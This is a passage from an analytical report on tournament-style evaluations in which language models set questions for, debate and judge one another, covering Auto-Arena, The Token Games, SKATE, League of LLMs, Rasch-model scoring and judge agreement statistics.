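Failures tend to recur beyond hand-picked examples. In LivingArena, the tournament in which ten models wrote questions for one another, each questioner played four games against each opponent. Chen and colleagues used the first two games to find subjects in which a model had failed a question, and the last two to see whether it failed new questions in the same subject. It failed 31.4% of the new questions, compared with 7.1% in subjects where it hadn't failed before. When a different model wrote the new questions,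 the failure rates were 18.3% and 3.6%.

Part of this gap probably arises because some models are weaker in every subject. But models that failed a question usually answered another one in the same subject correctly, so one failure is weak evidence about a subject as broad as natural science. A close variation like BANANA gives stronger evidence about one particular method but weaker evidence about everything else.

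### A tie broken and a style copied

In the debate about an infinite series, Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both began with correct answers, and the judges preferred GPT-4 Turbo only after reading the follow-ups. A model can get the right sum by remembering a formula, but explaining why the formula works requires more understanding. This is presumably why the raise instruction lets contestants ask about the reasons behind an answer.

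However, Zhao and colleagues don't report any mistake by Haiku in the later rounds, so GPT-4 Turbo's win is weaker evidence of a difference in ability than Yi-34B-Chat's repeated error.

The last published case is a roleplay debate between Haiku and Cohere's Command R+. At first, Haiku answered plainly, while Command R+ answered in the character's speaking style. In later rounds, Haiku adopted the style too, without being told to. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an interesting sign that models can learn from their opponents.

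This is also a problem for a ranking, because Haiku's later answers reflected partly its own ability and partly what it had picked up from Command R+. Suppose the stronger of two models always scores 8 out of 10, while the weaker one scores 5 on its first answer and, by copying, 7 on its next two. The average gap over three answers is then 1.7 points instead of 3. Criticism can have the same effect, since a contestant that explains an error clearly also shows its opponent how to avoid it.

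An organiser who wants to know what each model can do alone could ask it each follow-up question in a fresh conversation. Chen and colleagues do this in LivingArena, where the questioner sees the earlier results but the answerer sees only the new question. The contest then no longer tests how well a model uses feedback, which many users care about. If the debate stays in one conversation, its six answers shouldn't count as six independent tests, and it is safer to treat the whole debate as one result.

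### What each action can reveal

Responding tests a model's knowledge and reasoning, as an ordinary test does, and also whether it keeps a correct answer when its opponent challenges that answer. Criticising tests whether it can find errors in work it didn't write. To raise a good question, a model has to work out what its opponent doesn't understand and then write a clear problem that exposes the gap. Thinking could improve all of these, but it isn't scored directly because only the contestant sees it.

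Answering, criticising and raising questions are related but distinct abilities. In LivingArena, models' rankings as answerers and as questioners had a correlation of 0.758. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, was the second most accurate answerer, at 97.6%, but only 5.3% of the questions it wrote were valid and made an opponent fail. GPT-5.5 led on both measures, with 98.6% and 23.1%.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, measured models' strength as answerers and as "benchmarkers", which write questions and criticise the answers. They found a similar correlation of 0.69 between the two in maths. They considered rating critics separately from question writers but decided that the results couldn't support separate ratings. If an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy, or the critic may have missed an error.

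A single verdict on a debate mixes together the contestants' abilities to answer, criticise and raise questions. If judges want to know which contestant is the better critic, the organiser could occasionally give both the same answer with a known error in it and see which of them finds it.

### Criticism that sounds right but isn't

Auto-Arena's instructions require a criticism even when the opponent's answer is flawless. The contestant must then criticise something trivial or invent a fault, and it may do so confidently because it is competing.

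Models seem to be good critics when they don't have to find fault. Marro and colleagues had eight models write questions in 44 areas of maths and answer one another's. The model that wrote a question then either accepted each answer or pointed out a specific problem, which the two models could debate for up to five turns each. The six other models judged the dispute, and people with advanced degrees in maths or computer science settled it if the judges disagreed. The question writers accepted 1,201 of 1,819 answers and disputed the other 618. The published totals imply that they won about 593 of those disputes, or 96%.

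Even weak models criticised answers well. Marro and colleagues compared each model's critiques with the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which wasn't a contestant, and found 88% to 96% agreement. The models' accuracy in answering questions varied much more, from 16% to 99%, so finding an error in another model's answer seems much easier than answering without errors. The weakest critics may have had an easier job, though, since in the main contest each model checked answers to questions it had written itself.

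Models are worse at criticising themselves, which is a reason to use an opponent. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that checked its own answers marked only 4% as wrong when 27% were. Training it with a reward for accurate criticism raised the share of faulty reasoning steps it caught from 31.6% to 57.3%. Finding a specific fault is also harder than commenting in general, so a criticism in a debate can read well and still miss the error that matters. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), models that handle both images and text scored lower when they had to identify and correct errors than when they gave broader critiques.

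The 96% success rate probably wouldn't carry over to Auto-Arena. The critics in Marro and colleagues' contest accepted two-thirds of the answers, and Auto-Arena would have forced them to object to those too. The critics could also check and revise a critique up to five times before submitting it. They worked only in maths, where a critic can often prove an error is real. Auto-Arena's contestants also argue about essays and roleplay.

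The rules that Marro and colleagues gave their judges are a useful guide to what bad criticism looks like:

| Criticism | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| False | The critic objects that a proof never shows continuity, but its third line does | Rejected |
| Trivial | The critic objects to inconsistent notation that causes no confusion | Rejected |
| Wrong diagnosis | The critic calls a proof circular when it actually leaves out a case | Rejected |
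| Mixed | The critic finds one real error but makes a mistake of its own in another complaint | Upheld |

Under these rulings, a wrong answer still wins if the critic misidentifies the error. Upholding criticism that mixes correct and incorrect claims also rewards a contestant for adding several guesses to one good point, so Marro and colleagues allowed judges to reject a critique with too many claims, though the judges never needed to.

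A criticism in a transcript is suspect if it doesn't quote or identify a particular step, or if the critic's own answer to the seed question contains the same fault. Marro and colleagues treat an opponent's concession as confirmation that the criticism was right. That is risky in a tournament, because a model may give in to a confident objection even when its answer was correct.

The most effective remedy is probably to require evidence that a judge can check without redoing the whole problem, such as a counterexample, a faulty line of algebra or a program's failed test. Marro and colleagues call this evidence a witness. In one of their disputes, an answer gave the formula for the Hilbert-Schmidt norm instead of the trace norm, which a judge can check by looking up the two definitions. Both norms measure the size of an operator, a mathematical object that in simple cases is described by a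 list of numbers called eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 3 and 4, the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the Hilbert-Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

The organiser should also let a contestant report that it found no error, without losing credit. A short turn to reply to criticism would help too. Auto-Arena has no separate action for rebutting a criticism, so a contestant can do so only by using part of the 300 words meant for answering the next question.

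### Questions with no good answer

A contestant's question can be ambiguous, contradictory or based on a false premise. A contestant might ask, for example, how many arrangements BANANA has "given that it contains two As". If its opponent accepts the premise, it will divide 720 by 4 and answer 180, though the true answer is 60. A judge that doesn't count the letters might mark 180 as correct.

Strong models still write many flawed questions. Judges in LivingArena rejected an average of 16.4% of questions across the ten contestants, and 8.1% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most reliable questioner. Chen and colleagues read the rejected questions and found calculations that contradicted the questioner's own answer, and coding questions whose result depended on an unstated version of the programming language. Sometimes a model had identified a flaw while checking its question but left the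 question unchanged.

That rejection rate probably overstates the problem for debates. LivingArena requires the questioner to supply an answer and a way to check it, and rejects the question if any of three judges objects. Some rejected questions were therefore fine apart from a wrong answer key, which a debate doesn't need. But in Auto-Arena, nobody checks a follow-up question before the opponent has to answer it.

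The opponent often won't notice the flaw either. In *RPCBench* (2026), eleven models received requests for recommendations that contained a false or contradictory premise, and on average they detected only 51.5% of the flaws. When they noticed a flaw, they could usually locate it and respond sensibly. In *MMPCBench* (2026), models that handle images, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, raised no objection to about two-thirds of the faulty inputs and tried to complete the task. Models may do somewhat better in a debate, because they already expect an opponent to challenge them, but the instruction to respond doesn't mention that a question might be faulty.

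A debate should let a contestant object to a question by explaining what is wrong with it. Judges then need a rule for objections that succeed. Marro and colleagues drop the question and give neither side a point because, they argue, a meaningless question can't measure anyone's ability. LivingArena deducts one point from the questioner, the same amount that a successful question earns. The penalty seems better suited to a debate, since without it a contestant with no good question loses nothing by asking a bad one.

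Requiring the asker to answer its own question privately before the opponent sees it would catch some flaws earlier, especially if the asker can then try again. Marro and colleagues gave models up to five attempts to write a valid question and answer it correctly. The four strongest models always succeeded, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 8 of the 44 areas.

### Questions that are too easy

A trivial follow-up does less damage than a faulty one, but it wastes a turn. On average, LivingArena's contestants answered 88% of valid questions correctly, even though the questioners were trying to find their weaknesses. If contestants in a debate did as well and their answers were independent, they would get all four follow-ups right about 60% of the time (0.88⁴ = 0.60). Judges would then have to decide most debates on the quality of explanations and criticisms, as in the debate about the infinite series.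 Wrong answers would be even rarer in debates between two of the strongest models.

Easy questions are simple to spot in a transcript because the opponent answers at once and the critic adds nothing substantial. They are especially likely when the asker has little information about its opponent. Auto-Arena's contestants start each debate from scratch and raise only two questions each. LivingArena's questioners see the results of up to nine earlier questions in the same match and use those results to some extent. After an opponent's failure, the next question stayed in the same subject 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer.

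An organiser could therefore give contestants a short record of the opponent's mistakes in earlier debates. But models that debate late in the tournament would then face better-informed opponents than those that debate early, unless every contestant gets a record of the same length. A simpler option is to add a round, so that a contestant can follow up on what its first question revealed. This makes each debate longer, more expensive and more likely to drift from the original subject.

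### Favourite subjects and drift

A contestant may steer its questions towards subjects it is strong in. Linking each question to the opponent's previous answer limits this only loosely. For example, after an answer about the physics of black holes, a contestant could ask about the mathematics, the history of the theory or how to program a simulation.

One debate can't show that a contestant favours a subject, because its opponent may really be weak there. The organiser can compare the contestant's questions across many opponents. If it raises the same subject against all of them, the choice probably reflects the asker. If an opponent also fails in that subject when other models ask the questions, the weakness is real and the asker was right to pursue it.

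LivingArena discourages repetition through its scoring. A questioner gets a full point for each of its first two successful questions in a subject, half a point for the third and a fifth of a point for any after that, though successful questions in the last two of the ten rounds always earn full points. Where each contestant asks only two questions in a debate, a rule like this would have to count questions across debates. It might not be worth adding, since letting models choose their subjects made little difference to LivingArena's overall ranking.

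Debates can also drift from the seed question without either side intending it. *Stay Focused* (2025) measured this in debates where several models work together on a problem. Drift occurred in 76% to 89% of debates on tasks with open-ended answers and in 7% to 21% on highly complex tasks. Eight experts examined 170 of the debates that had drifted. The most common problems were a lack of progress (35% of cases), low-quality feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%).

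These figures don't apply directly to a tournament, where follow-ups are supposed to move beyond the seed question. BANANA differs from LETTER but tests the same skill. Auto-Arena's short format also limits how far a debate can move from the seed question. If contestants follow the raise instruction, a third-round question builds on an answer to either the seed question or a first follow-up, so it is at most two steps from the seed.

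Two steps can still change the skill being tested. A debate that begins with an integral and ends with who invented calculus still counts as maths in the results, although half of it tested knowledge of history. Auto-Arena gives contestants the seed question only at the start, and later prompts contain just the opponent's latest response and the list of actions to take. Repeating the seed question and its category in every prompt would be a simple precaution.

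The organiser could also have a separate model read each question a contestant raises and flag those that no longer test the original skill. *Stay Focused* proposes a similar detector and a correction method that fixed 31% of the cases of drift. In a tournament, asking the contestant for a new question before its opponent replies is probably simpler, because nothing else in the debate depends on the bad question yet.

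## Letting contestants set problems that can be checked

In a problem duel, contestants write questions for each other but don't debate. A program or an answer key determines who is right, so nobody has to judge who argued better. A contestant can't win with a confident but false criticism, and in the strictest versions, a contestant who writes a faulty question loses a point before the opponent sees it.

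### Fior against Tartaglia

Mathematicians in Renaissance Italy won fame by setting each other problems in public. In the best-known contest, held in 1535, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems. All of Fior's reduced to one type of equation, such as x³ + 6x = 20, for which his teacher Scipione del Ferro had left him a secret method. Tartaglia found a method shortly before the deadline and solved all thirty, while Fior made little progress with Tartaglia's more varied set.

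Spectators could see who had won without understanding the method. To check that x = 2 solves the equation above, they only had to work out that 2³ + 6 × 2 = 20. Fior took a risk by setting only problems that depended on the same method, because Tartaglia could solve them all once he had found it.

### How The Token Games works

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) adapted this kind of duel for language models. Each puzzle is a short Python program that takes an input and returns True or False. To solve it, a model has to find an input for which the program returns True.

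One puzzle from Claude Opus 4.8 requires a whole number between 10¹⁸ and 10⁶⁰ that is both square and triangular. A smaller number with both properties is 36, which is 6 × 6 and also 1 + 2 + … + 8. The program tests for the two properties but does not show how to find such a number. GPT-5.4 answered 2,507,180,834,294,496,361, which is the square of 1,583,407,981. Opus's own solution was much larger, but the program accepts both.

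A round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a puzzle and a sample solution, and can reason in private first.
2. A computer runs the puzzle on the sample solution. If the program returns False, crashes or takes too long, the opponent scores a point and the round ends.
3. Otherwise, the opponent receives the puzzle without the proposer's notes and submits an input.
4. If the program rejects this input, the proposer scores a point. If it accepts the input, nobody scores.

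The two models swap roles after every round. A duel lasts 14 rounds, so each model proposes seven puzzles. The model with more points wins. The proposer sees the earlier puzzles and their results, so it can make the next one easier or harder.

The second step removes the largest cause of self-bias, which is mistakes in an answer key that a contestant wrote. There is no key to get wrong because the program checks whether an answer is a solution, and the sample only proves that a solution exists.

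### What happened in 918 duels

Henniger and Poesia entered 18 models. Each pair played six duels, with each model going first in three, for a total of 918 duels and 12,852 puzzles.

| Outcome | Puzzles | Share | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer's own solution fails | 3,621 | 28.2% | Opponent |
| The opponent solves the puzzle | 7,141 | 55.6% | Nobody |
| The opponent fails | 2,090 | 16.3% | Proposer |

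Proposers therefore lost points for faulty puzzles more often than they gained points for hard ones. Gemini 3 Flash was overambitious and failed 52% of its own puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only 2% of its own, but its opponents solved 84% of them. GPT-5.4 won 60% of the rounds in which it proposed, and GPT-5.5 came second with 38%.

Many of the failures were arithmetic errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro set the problem of finding large whole numbers u and v with u² − 61v² = 1, a famous challenge Pierre de Fermat set in 1657. Its solution used the correct theory but multiplied large numbers incorrectly, so it lost the point. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a small code-breaking puzzle and gave an incorrect solution, 123456.

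Other proposers overlooked shortcuts in their own puzzles. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one that was meant to require some number theory, but GPT-5.5 found that the program accepted 1 as an answer. GPT-5.5 built a puzzle from the first block of Bitcoin's transaction record that would normally take billions of trials to solve, but Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the number. Using a famous problem is risky because the opponent's training data probably includes it.

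Proposers made their puzzles harder as a duel went on. Opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 74% in the fourteenth. Some of the harder puzzles were too hard for the proposers themselves, who failed their own puzzles 28% of the time, up from 23%.

The ranking was stable across the three repetitions. If each repetition is treated as a separate tournament, the rank correlation between any two is about 0.95. Single duels were less predictable. When the same two models met three times with the same one going first, the outcome was the same every time in 61% of pairings, and each model won at least once in 18%.

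Only one opponent attempted each puzzle, so a proposer might have won points by exploiting a weakness peculiar to that opponent. To check, Henniger and Poesia gave the valid puzzles to three further solvers, one of which, Grok 4 Fast, was also a contestant. Ranking proposers by how hard these solvers found their puzzles gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many opponents their puzzles had beaten, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Models also had no measurable advantage on puzzles by a model from their own company, which suggests that shared training matters less when a program checks the answers.

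### Puzzles that are easier to write than to solve

A proposer has a large advantage because it can start from the answer. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a few seconds, but finding those two factors from 8,051 takes much longer. GPT-5.4 used this trick with larger numbers to win a point against Grok 4.20, setting a puzzle whose intended answer was a 39-digit prime factor of a longer number.

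The strongest proposers relied heavily on puzzles of this sort. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and 48% of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles an input in a way meant to be impractical to reverse. The three additional solvers solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles, compared with 94% of those about the digits of a number.

Henniger and Poesia also asked every model to solve its own valid puzzles again without its notes. On average the models solved 90%, but GPT-5.4 solved only 83%. It probably couldn't have solved some of its own winning puzzles as an opponent. Those puzzles are still valid under the rules, and building them without a calculator takes skill, but an opponent's failure to solve one is weaker evidence of bad reasoning.

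This would become a serious problem if contestants could run code. A proposer could pick a long random number, compute its hash and ask for the original, and nobody would solve it. An organiser who wants to test models with their usual tools would have to ban hashing and similar functions. A more general fix is to make the proposer solve its own puzzle in a fresh conversation before the opponent sees it. This adds one request per round.

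### Maths problems and the Rasch model

Many maths problems don't come with a program that recognises the right answer. For example, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem about counting the subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave the answer as 199, but the correct answer is 98. Under the rules of The Token Games, the model would need a way to check its own answer, and counting problems rarely have a quick one.

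A maths tournament between 19 models used GPT-5.4 as a verifier instead. Each model wrote five problems in each of six assigned areas of mathematics. For each problem, it drafted instructions, wrote the problem, and then made it harder. All the other models tried to solve it. The verifier removed badly posed problems and corrected the problem-setter's answer if the solvers had found a better one, as happened with the subsets.

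The verifier removed only 11 of the 570 problems. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the check on 414 problems, its decisions on which to keep matched the verifier's 97.5% of the time, and their answers matched on 99.4% of the problems both kept. But both models were also contestants and finished in the top two places. Their agreement can't rule out shared mistakes, so a verifier from outside the tournament would be safer.

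No model gets credit for solving its own problems, so the author of the hardest ones has the easiest exam, much as Claude gained in peer-examination from never facing its own strict marking. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for school tests, corrects for this by estimating the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the problems together. If a solver has ability θ and a problem has difficulty b, the chance that the solver gets it right is

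P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when ability is one unit lower.

Suppose that A and B only answer each other's problems, while a third model, C, answers both sets:

| Solver | On A's problems | On B's problems |
|---|---|---|
| A | – | 73% |
| B | 27% | – |
| C | 12% | 50% |

A's raw score is far higher than B's because A's problems are much harder, as C's results show. The natural logarithm of C's odds of success is ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2, on A's problems and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 on B's, so A's problems are two units harder. If B's problems have difficulty 0, A's have difficulty 2. A's log-odds on B's problems are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so A has ability 0 + 1 = 1. B's log-odds on A's problems are about −1, so B has ability 2 − 1 = 1. The two models are equally good solvers, and A is the better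 question writer.

The maths tournament rated each author by the difficulty of its problems. When every model solves a problem, lowering its estimated difficulty always improves the formula's fit, so the estimate falls without limit. The estimate likewise rises without limit for a problem that no model solves. An organiser therefore has to cap the difficulties, and the choice of cap affects the author ratings. This matters a good deal in practice, since about 39% of the problems in this tournament were solved by every model.

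The overall rating was the average of each model's ratings for solving and writing problems. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, with 2268 against 2214 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had the higher writing rating, 1624 against 1473, and came first overall by 1919 to 1870. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the top two isn't certain.

### Predicting what a program prints

SKATE, the tournament by Gould and colleagues in which models earn points for both asking and answering, uses a third kind of checkable problem. The contestant sees a short program and predicts its output. A trivial example is a program that counts the letter r in "strawberry" and prints 3. Running the program gives the right answer, so the answer key is correct even if the asker can't predict the output itself.

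Six models played 50 rounds. In each round, every model had three attempts to write a program that ran without errors, together with nine wrong answers. The program also had to differ enough from the model's earlier questions, according to a numerical measure of text similarity. All six models then answered every question, including their own.

The questions were multiple choice, and a model's answer can depend on which options it sees and their order. Gould and colleagues therefore asked each question repeatedly, each time showing the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones in random order, until the standard error of the model's accuracy fell below 0.05. For a model that is right half the time, this takes about 100 attempts, because √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05.

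The ideal question is one that the asker can answer but its opponents can't. The prompt advises models to aim for questions they would get right 60% to 80% of the time, and shows them how they did on their earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 used this information to write gradually harder questions. But Claude 3.5 Haiku never wrote a question it could answer more than 55% of the time.

The points in the prompt are there only to motivate the models and don't count toward the ranking, which is based solely on the models' answers. One model beats another on a question if its accuracy is at least 0.05 higher. Sonnet 4 came first by a wide margin.

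The most useful result for an organiser is that weaker models can write questions that rank stronger ones. Gould and colleagues first had the four weakest models compete among themselves, then gave their questions to Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. They took the top two places, in the same order as when they later joined the tournament and wrote questions too. This could help when examiners stronger than the contestants are scarce, but it only works if the stronger models still get some of the questions wrong, and it has been tried on only two stronger models so far.

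Gould and colleagues also found that most models did best on their own questions, but only after removing the questions the asker itself got wrong. That filter raises the asker's score on the remaining questions, so it would produce much the same pattern even without self-bias.

### When contestants mark the answers

In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models took turns writing a question in maths or programming, along with a reference answer. The other seven answered it independently. Every model then marked all the answers except its own, using the reference answer as a guide. In maths the markers ranked the answers, with six points for the best and none for the worst, and in programming they gave marks out of 100 for criteria such as correctness, speed and readability.

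Guo and colleagues' method is only partly a problem duel, because models mark the answers. At least three people checked each question and reference answer, and they found none that were unsolvable or inconsistent. But the models judged programs by reading them, which is less reliable than running them on test cases.

Marking by contestants also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI's three models gave programming answers from their own family an average of 79.9, and answers from other models 70.9. Guo and colleagues suggest that this could be favouritism or that the OpenAI answers could have been better. Their published averages imply that the other five models also scored the OpenAI answers higher, by about 7 points, so answer quality probably explains most of the 9-point gap and favouritism could explain only about 2 points.

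The league was small, with five questions per model in each subject. Across five runs in maths, the top four models overlapped by 70.7% on average. Ranking the eight models at random would give an average overlap of 50%, yet Guo and colleagues call their result high stability. The three repetitions of The Token Games agreed much more closely, though each used far more questions.

### Are good solvers good question writers?

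Reports on these contests seem to disagree about whether models that are good at solving problems are also good at setting them. Henniger and Poesia found a strong correlation of 0.81 between models' success in the two roles. The organisers of the maths tournament called the two abilities partially decoupled, and Guo and colleagues called them decoupled.

The correlations differ less than the papers' wording suggests. The ratings from the maths tournament give a rank correlation of 0.59 between solving problems and writing them. LivingArena, at 0.76, and the contest by Marro and colleagues, at 0.69, fall between that figure and the highest of the four. All four are clearly positive, and none is close to 1.

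Guo and colleagues give no correlation between solving questions and writing hard ones. Their main example is OpenAI's o3-mini, which was the second-best solver in programming but wrote some of the easiest questions. With only eight models, a true correlation of 0.7 could easily be measured as anything from about 0 to 0.94, and five questions are very few for judging how well a model writes them. Their results are compatible with the others and can't support the claim that the two abilities are unrelated.

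Part of the remaining difference comes from which models take part. The Token Games included two very weak models, GPT-4o and Qwen3 Coder, which came last in both roles. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.73.

The contests also use different standards for a good question. In The Token Games, a proposer has to solve its own puzzle, so poor solvers are poor proposers almost by definition. In the maths tournament, an author could get full credit for a hard problem that it had answered wrongly, because the verifier corrected the answer. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning set to low, was the worst solver of the 19 models in that tournament but the eighth-best author. It would probably have lost many of those points in The Token Games. When proposers in The Token Games are compared only on how often their valid puzzles beat the opponent, the correlation between proposing and solving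 drops from 0.81 to 0.72.

Good solvers usually write good questions, especially when they have to know the answers, but there are large exceptions. Grok 4.20 was the seventh-best solver in the maths tournament and the worst author. Someone choosing a model to write exam questions or training problems shouldn't rely on a ranking of solvers.

### The scoring rule decides which skill counts

Because proposing and solving are different skills, a combined ranking depends on how much weight each one gets, and that weight may not be obvious from the rules. In The Token Games, each model proposes as often as it solves, but a solved puzzle earns nothing, so strong solvers gain little from their skill.

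GPT-5.5 with its reasoning set to low was the fifth-best solver of the 18 models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the fifteenth. Yet Haiku finished 11th overall and GPT-5.5 on low finished 14th. Their points across all their duels explain why:

| Source of points | GPT-5.5, low reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent failed its puzzle | +68 | +13 |
| It failed its own puzzle | −474 | −23 |
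| Opponent failed the opponent's own puzzle | +219 | +176 |
| It failed the opponent's puzzle | −53 | −164 |
| Total | −240 | +2 |

Haiku wrote puzzles so easy that its opponents solved 95% of them, but it almost never lost a point for a faulty one. GPT-5.5 at its low setting wrote much harder puzzles and failed to solve two-thirds of them itself. The rules rewarded Haiku for writing easy, valid puzzles more than they rewarded GPT-5.5 for being better at solving them.

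If solving a puzzle earned a point instead, GPT-5.5 on low would gain 442 points for the puzzles it solved and lose 172 for those its opponents solved, bringing its total to +30. Haiku would gain 374 and lose 678, bringing its total to −302. The two models would swap places with the same answers, although in a real tournament they might write different puzzles under the new rule.

Across the whole tournament, too, the balance of points won and lost varied about twice as much between models when they were proposing as when they were solving. Ranking models by their wins as proposers minus their failures on their own puzzles gives an order that correlates at 0.97 with the overall ranking. The correlation is only 0.82 for the share of opponents' valid puzzles that each model solved. Henniger and Poesia themselves found that rating models on proposing alone changed the overall order by only two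 swaps between neighbouring models.

In the maths tournament, by contrast, solving had more influence than writing on the final order. The tournament averaged the two ratings equally, but the solving ratings were about one and a half times as spread out as the writing ratings. SKATE and League of LLMs rank models on their answers alone.

An organiser should decide which skill matters before choosing a rule. Most people who use a chatbot want it to solve their problems and will never ask it to write puzzles. For them, the SKATE approach makes most sense, because contestants supply new questions but are scored only on their answers. If both skills matter, publishing two ratings is better than publishing one average with hidden weights.

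### Which tasks don't fit

Checkable answers remove most of the arguments about who won. The style and length of an answer stop mattering, and anyone can run the program again to confirm the result. But the check is literal. Claude Opus 4.8 once gave the exact answer Gemini 3.1 Pro intended, but lost the point because it put the answer between backticks, the marks programmers use to set off code. An organiser can prevent this by stripping such marks before running the check, or by letting the model resubmit if its answer isn't in a valid format.

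A program also checks only the final answer, so it can't distinguish a sound argument from a lucky guess, or a clear explanation from a confusing one. These contests don't test whether a model can find an error in someone else's reasoning or learn from criticism, which a debate is at least meant to do.

The larger drawback is that problem duels limit the range of subjects. Of the eight categories in Auto-Arena, maths, coding and reasoning suit a problem duel well, and so do the parts of science and extraction that have definite answers. Writing, roleplay and most of the humanities don't, because no program can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a historical argument is fair.

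Gould and colleagues argue that the format is broader than it looks, because people can turn many tasks into programs, including chess positions, routes across a grid and the faces of a rotating die. But when models chose their own topics, they mostly wrote questions about algorithms and programming. In The Token Games, 85% of puzzles involved mathematics, cryptography or programs that refer to themselves, and nearly half used modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. These shared habits limit what the ranking covers, even when every answer is marked correctly. An organiser could assign topics, as the maths tournament did, but only ones with checkable answers.

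A tournament could use duels for maths and code and debates for everything else, with a separate ranking for each. The debates would then cover the subjects where the winner is hardest to determine.

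## Judging the debate

When no program can check who was right, a judge has to read the debate and pick a winner. Auto-Arena uses a committee of five models as judges. The ranking comes entirely from their verdicts, so good questions and a fair format achieve little if the judges reward the wrong things.

### Auto-Arena's committee

For each debate, the judges are the five highest-ranked models so far, leaving out the contestants and any model from the same family as either. GPT-4 Turbo can't judge a debate involving GPT-3.5, for example. No ranking exists before the first debates, so Zhao and colleagues choose the first judges by MMLU score.

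The committee reaches its verdict in three steps:

1. Each judge reads the whole debate alone, writes a short explanation and votes for A, for B or for a tie.
2. Each judge reads the other judges' verdicts and keeps or changes its own.
3. The majority of the revised votes decides the winner.

Choosing the five best models as judges isn't very selective, because the main tournament had nine models and the exclusions leave only six or seven eligible. Weak models therefore often judge strong ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the nine, can't judge its own debates, so only weaker models judge them.

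Five votes can also split two for A, two for B and one for a tie. Zhao and colleagues don't describe a rule for this case. Calling the debate a tie is the obvious choice, but an organiser should set the rule in advance.

### How much the judges agree

Two randomly chosen judges gave the same verdict 53% of the time before the discussion and 64% of the time after it. Zhao and colleagues compare the 64% with the 67% agreement among people who judged answers in MT-Bench, and conclude that discussion brings the committee up to human level. But those people presumably voted without reading one another's reasons, so it would be fairer to compare their agreement with the judges' 53% before discussion.

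Judges sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of debates on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge votes for A, B or a tie. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two judges each vote for A 40% of the time, B 40% and a tie 20%, they would agree by chance on 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36% of debates. If they actually agree on 53%, kappa is (0.53 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.27.

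| Measure in Auto-Arena | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges give the same verdict | 53% | 64% |
| Kappa between two judges | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Kappa between one judge and the majority vote | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The figures in the middle row come from an appendix. The chart captions there describe them as agreement with the majority vote, but the text describes them as agreement among judges, which fits their lower values better.

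The bottom row looks much better partly because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority. Suppose five judges choose between A and B by flipping coins. A judge ends up in the majority whenever at least two of the other four match its vote, which happens 69% of the time. Kappa is then (0.69 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.38, nearly as high as the 0.41 that Auto-Arena's judges reached before their discussion. Kappa between pairs of judges is more informative, because coin-flippers would score 0 on it. Auto-Arena's judges scored 0.16, which is better than chance but still very low.

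The table also suggests that judges dropped many of their tie votes during the discussion. Agreement of 53% and a kappa of 0.16 imply chance agreement of about 44%. After the discussion, the same calculation gives 51%, close to the 50% expected when nobody votes for a tie and the votes divide evenly between A and B. If kappa had stayed at 0.16, the rise in chance agreement alone would have raised agreement from 53% to about 59%, roughly half of the reported gain. This is only an approximation because the published figures are averages over many pairs of judges.

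### What discussion adds

A judge might change its vote because another judge pointed out a real error or because it was outnumbered. Both kinds of change raise agreement, but only the first makes the verdict more accurate.

Suppose each of five judges independently picks the better contestant 70% of the time. Any two judges agree 58% of the time, and the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five then adopt the view of whichever judge writes most forcefully, and that judge is no more accurate than the others, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy falls to 70%. If they all join the first-round majority instead, agreement also rises to 100%, but the discussion costs money without changing the winner.

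Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the discussion changed the winner, or whether the new winner was the better model. They did find that the final ranking matched human votes slightly less well without the discussion, so it may help a little. A more direct test would use maths debates in which exactly one contestant answered the seed question correctly. The organiser could count how often the committee picks that contestant before and after the discussion.

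Discussion also uses more tokens than asking extra judges. By Zhao and colleagues' estimates, five judges who discuss a debate read about 56,000 tokens and write 1,600. Nine judges who each vote once would read about 47,000 and write the same amount. If each judge is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. A nine-model tournament doesn't have nine eligible judges, so the organiser would have to bring in models that aren't competing.

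In practice, judges aren't independent, and a larger committee doesn't remove mistakes that they all make. Suppose that in 20% of debates every judge falls for a smooth but false argument, and in the rest each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall, but a committee of five is right only 79% of the time, and even a much larger committee can't exceed 80%. This is a reason to choose judges that differ from one another, even if their average ability is somewhat lower.

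However, the strength of the judges still matters. Yi-34B-Chat agreed with the majority much less often than GPT-4 Turbo did, and Zhao and colleagues think weaker models are worse judges. Giving every judge an equal vote makes sense only if all of them can follow the debate.

### Choosing judges by the ranking they produce

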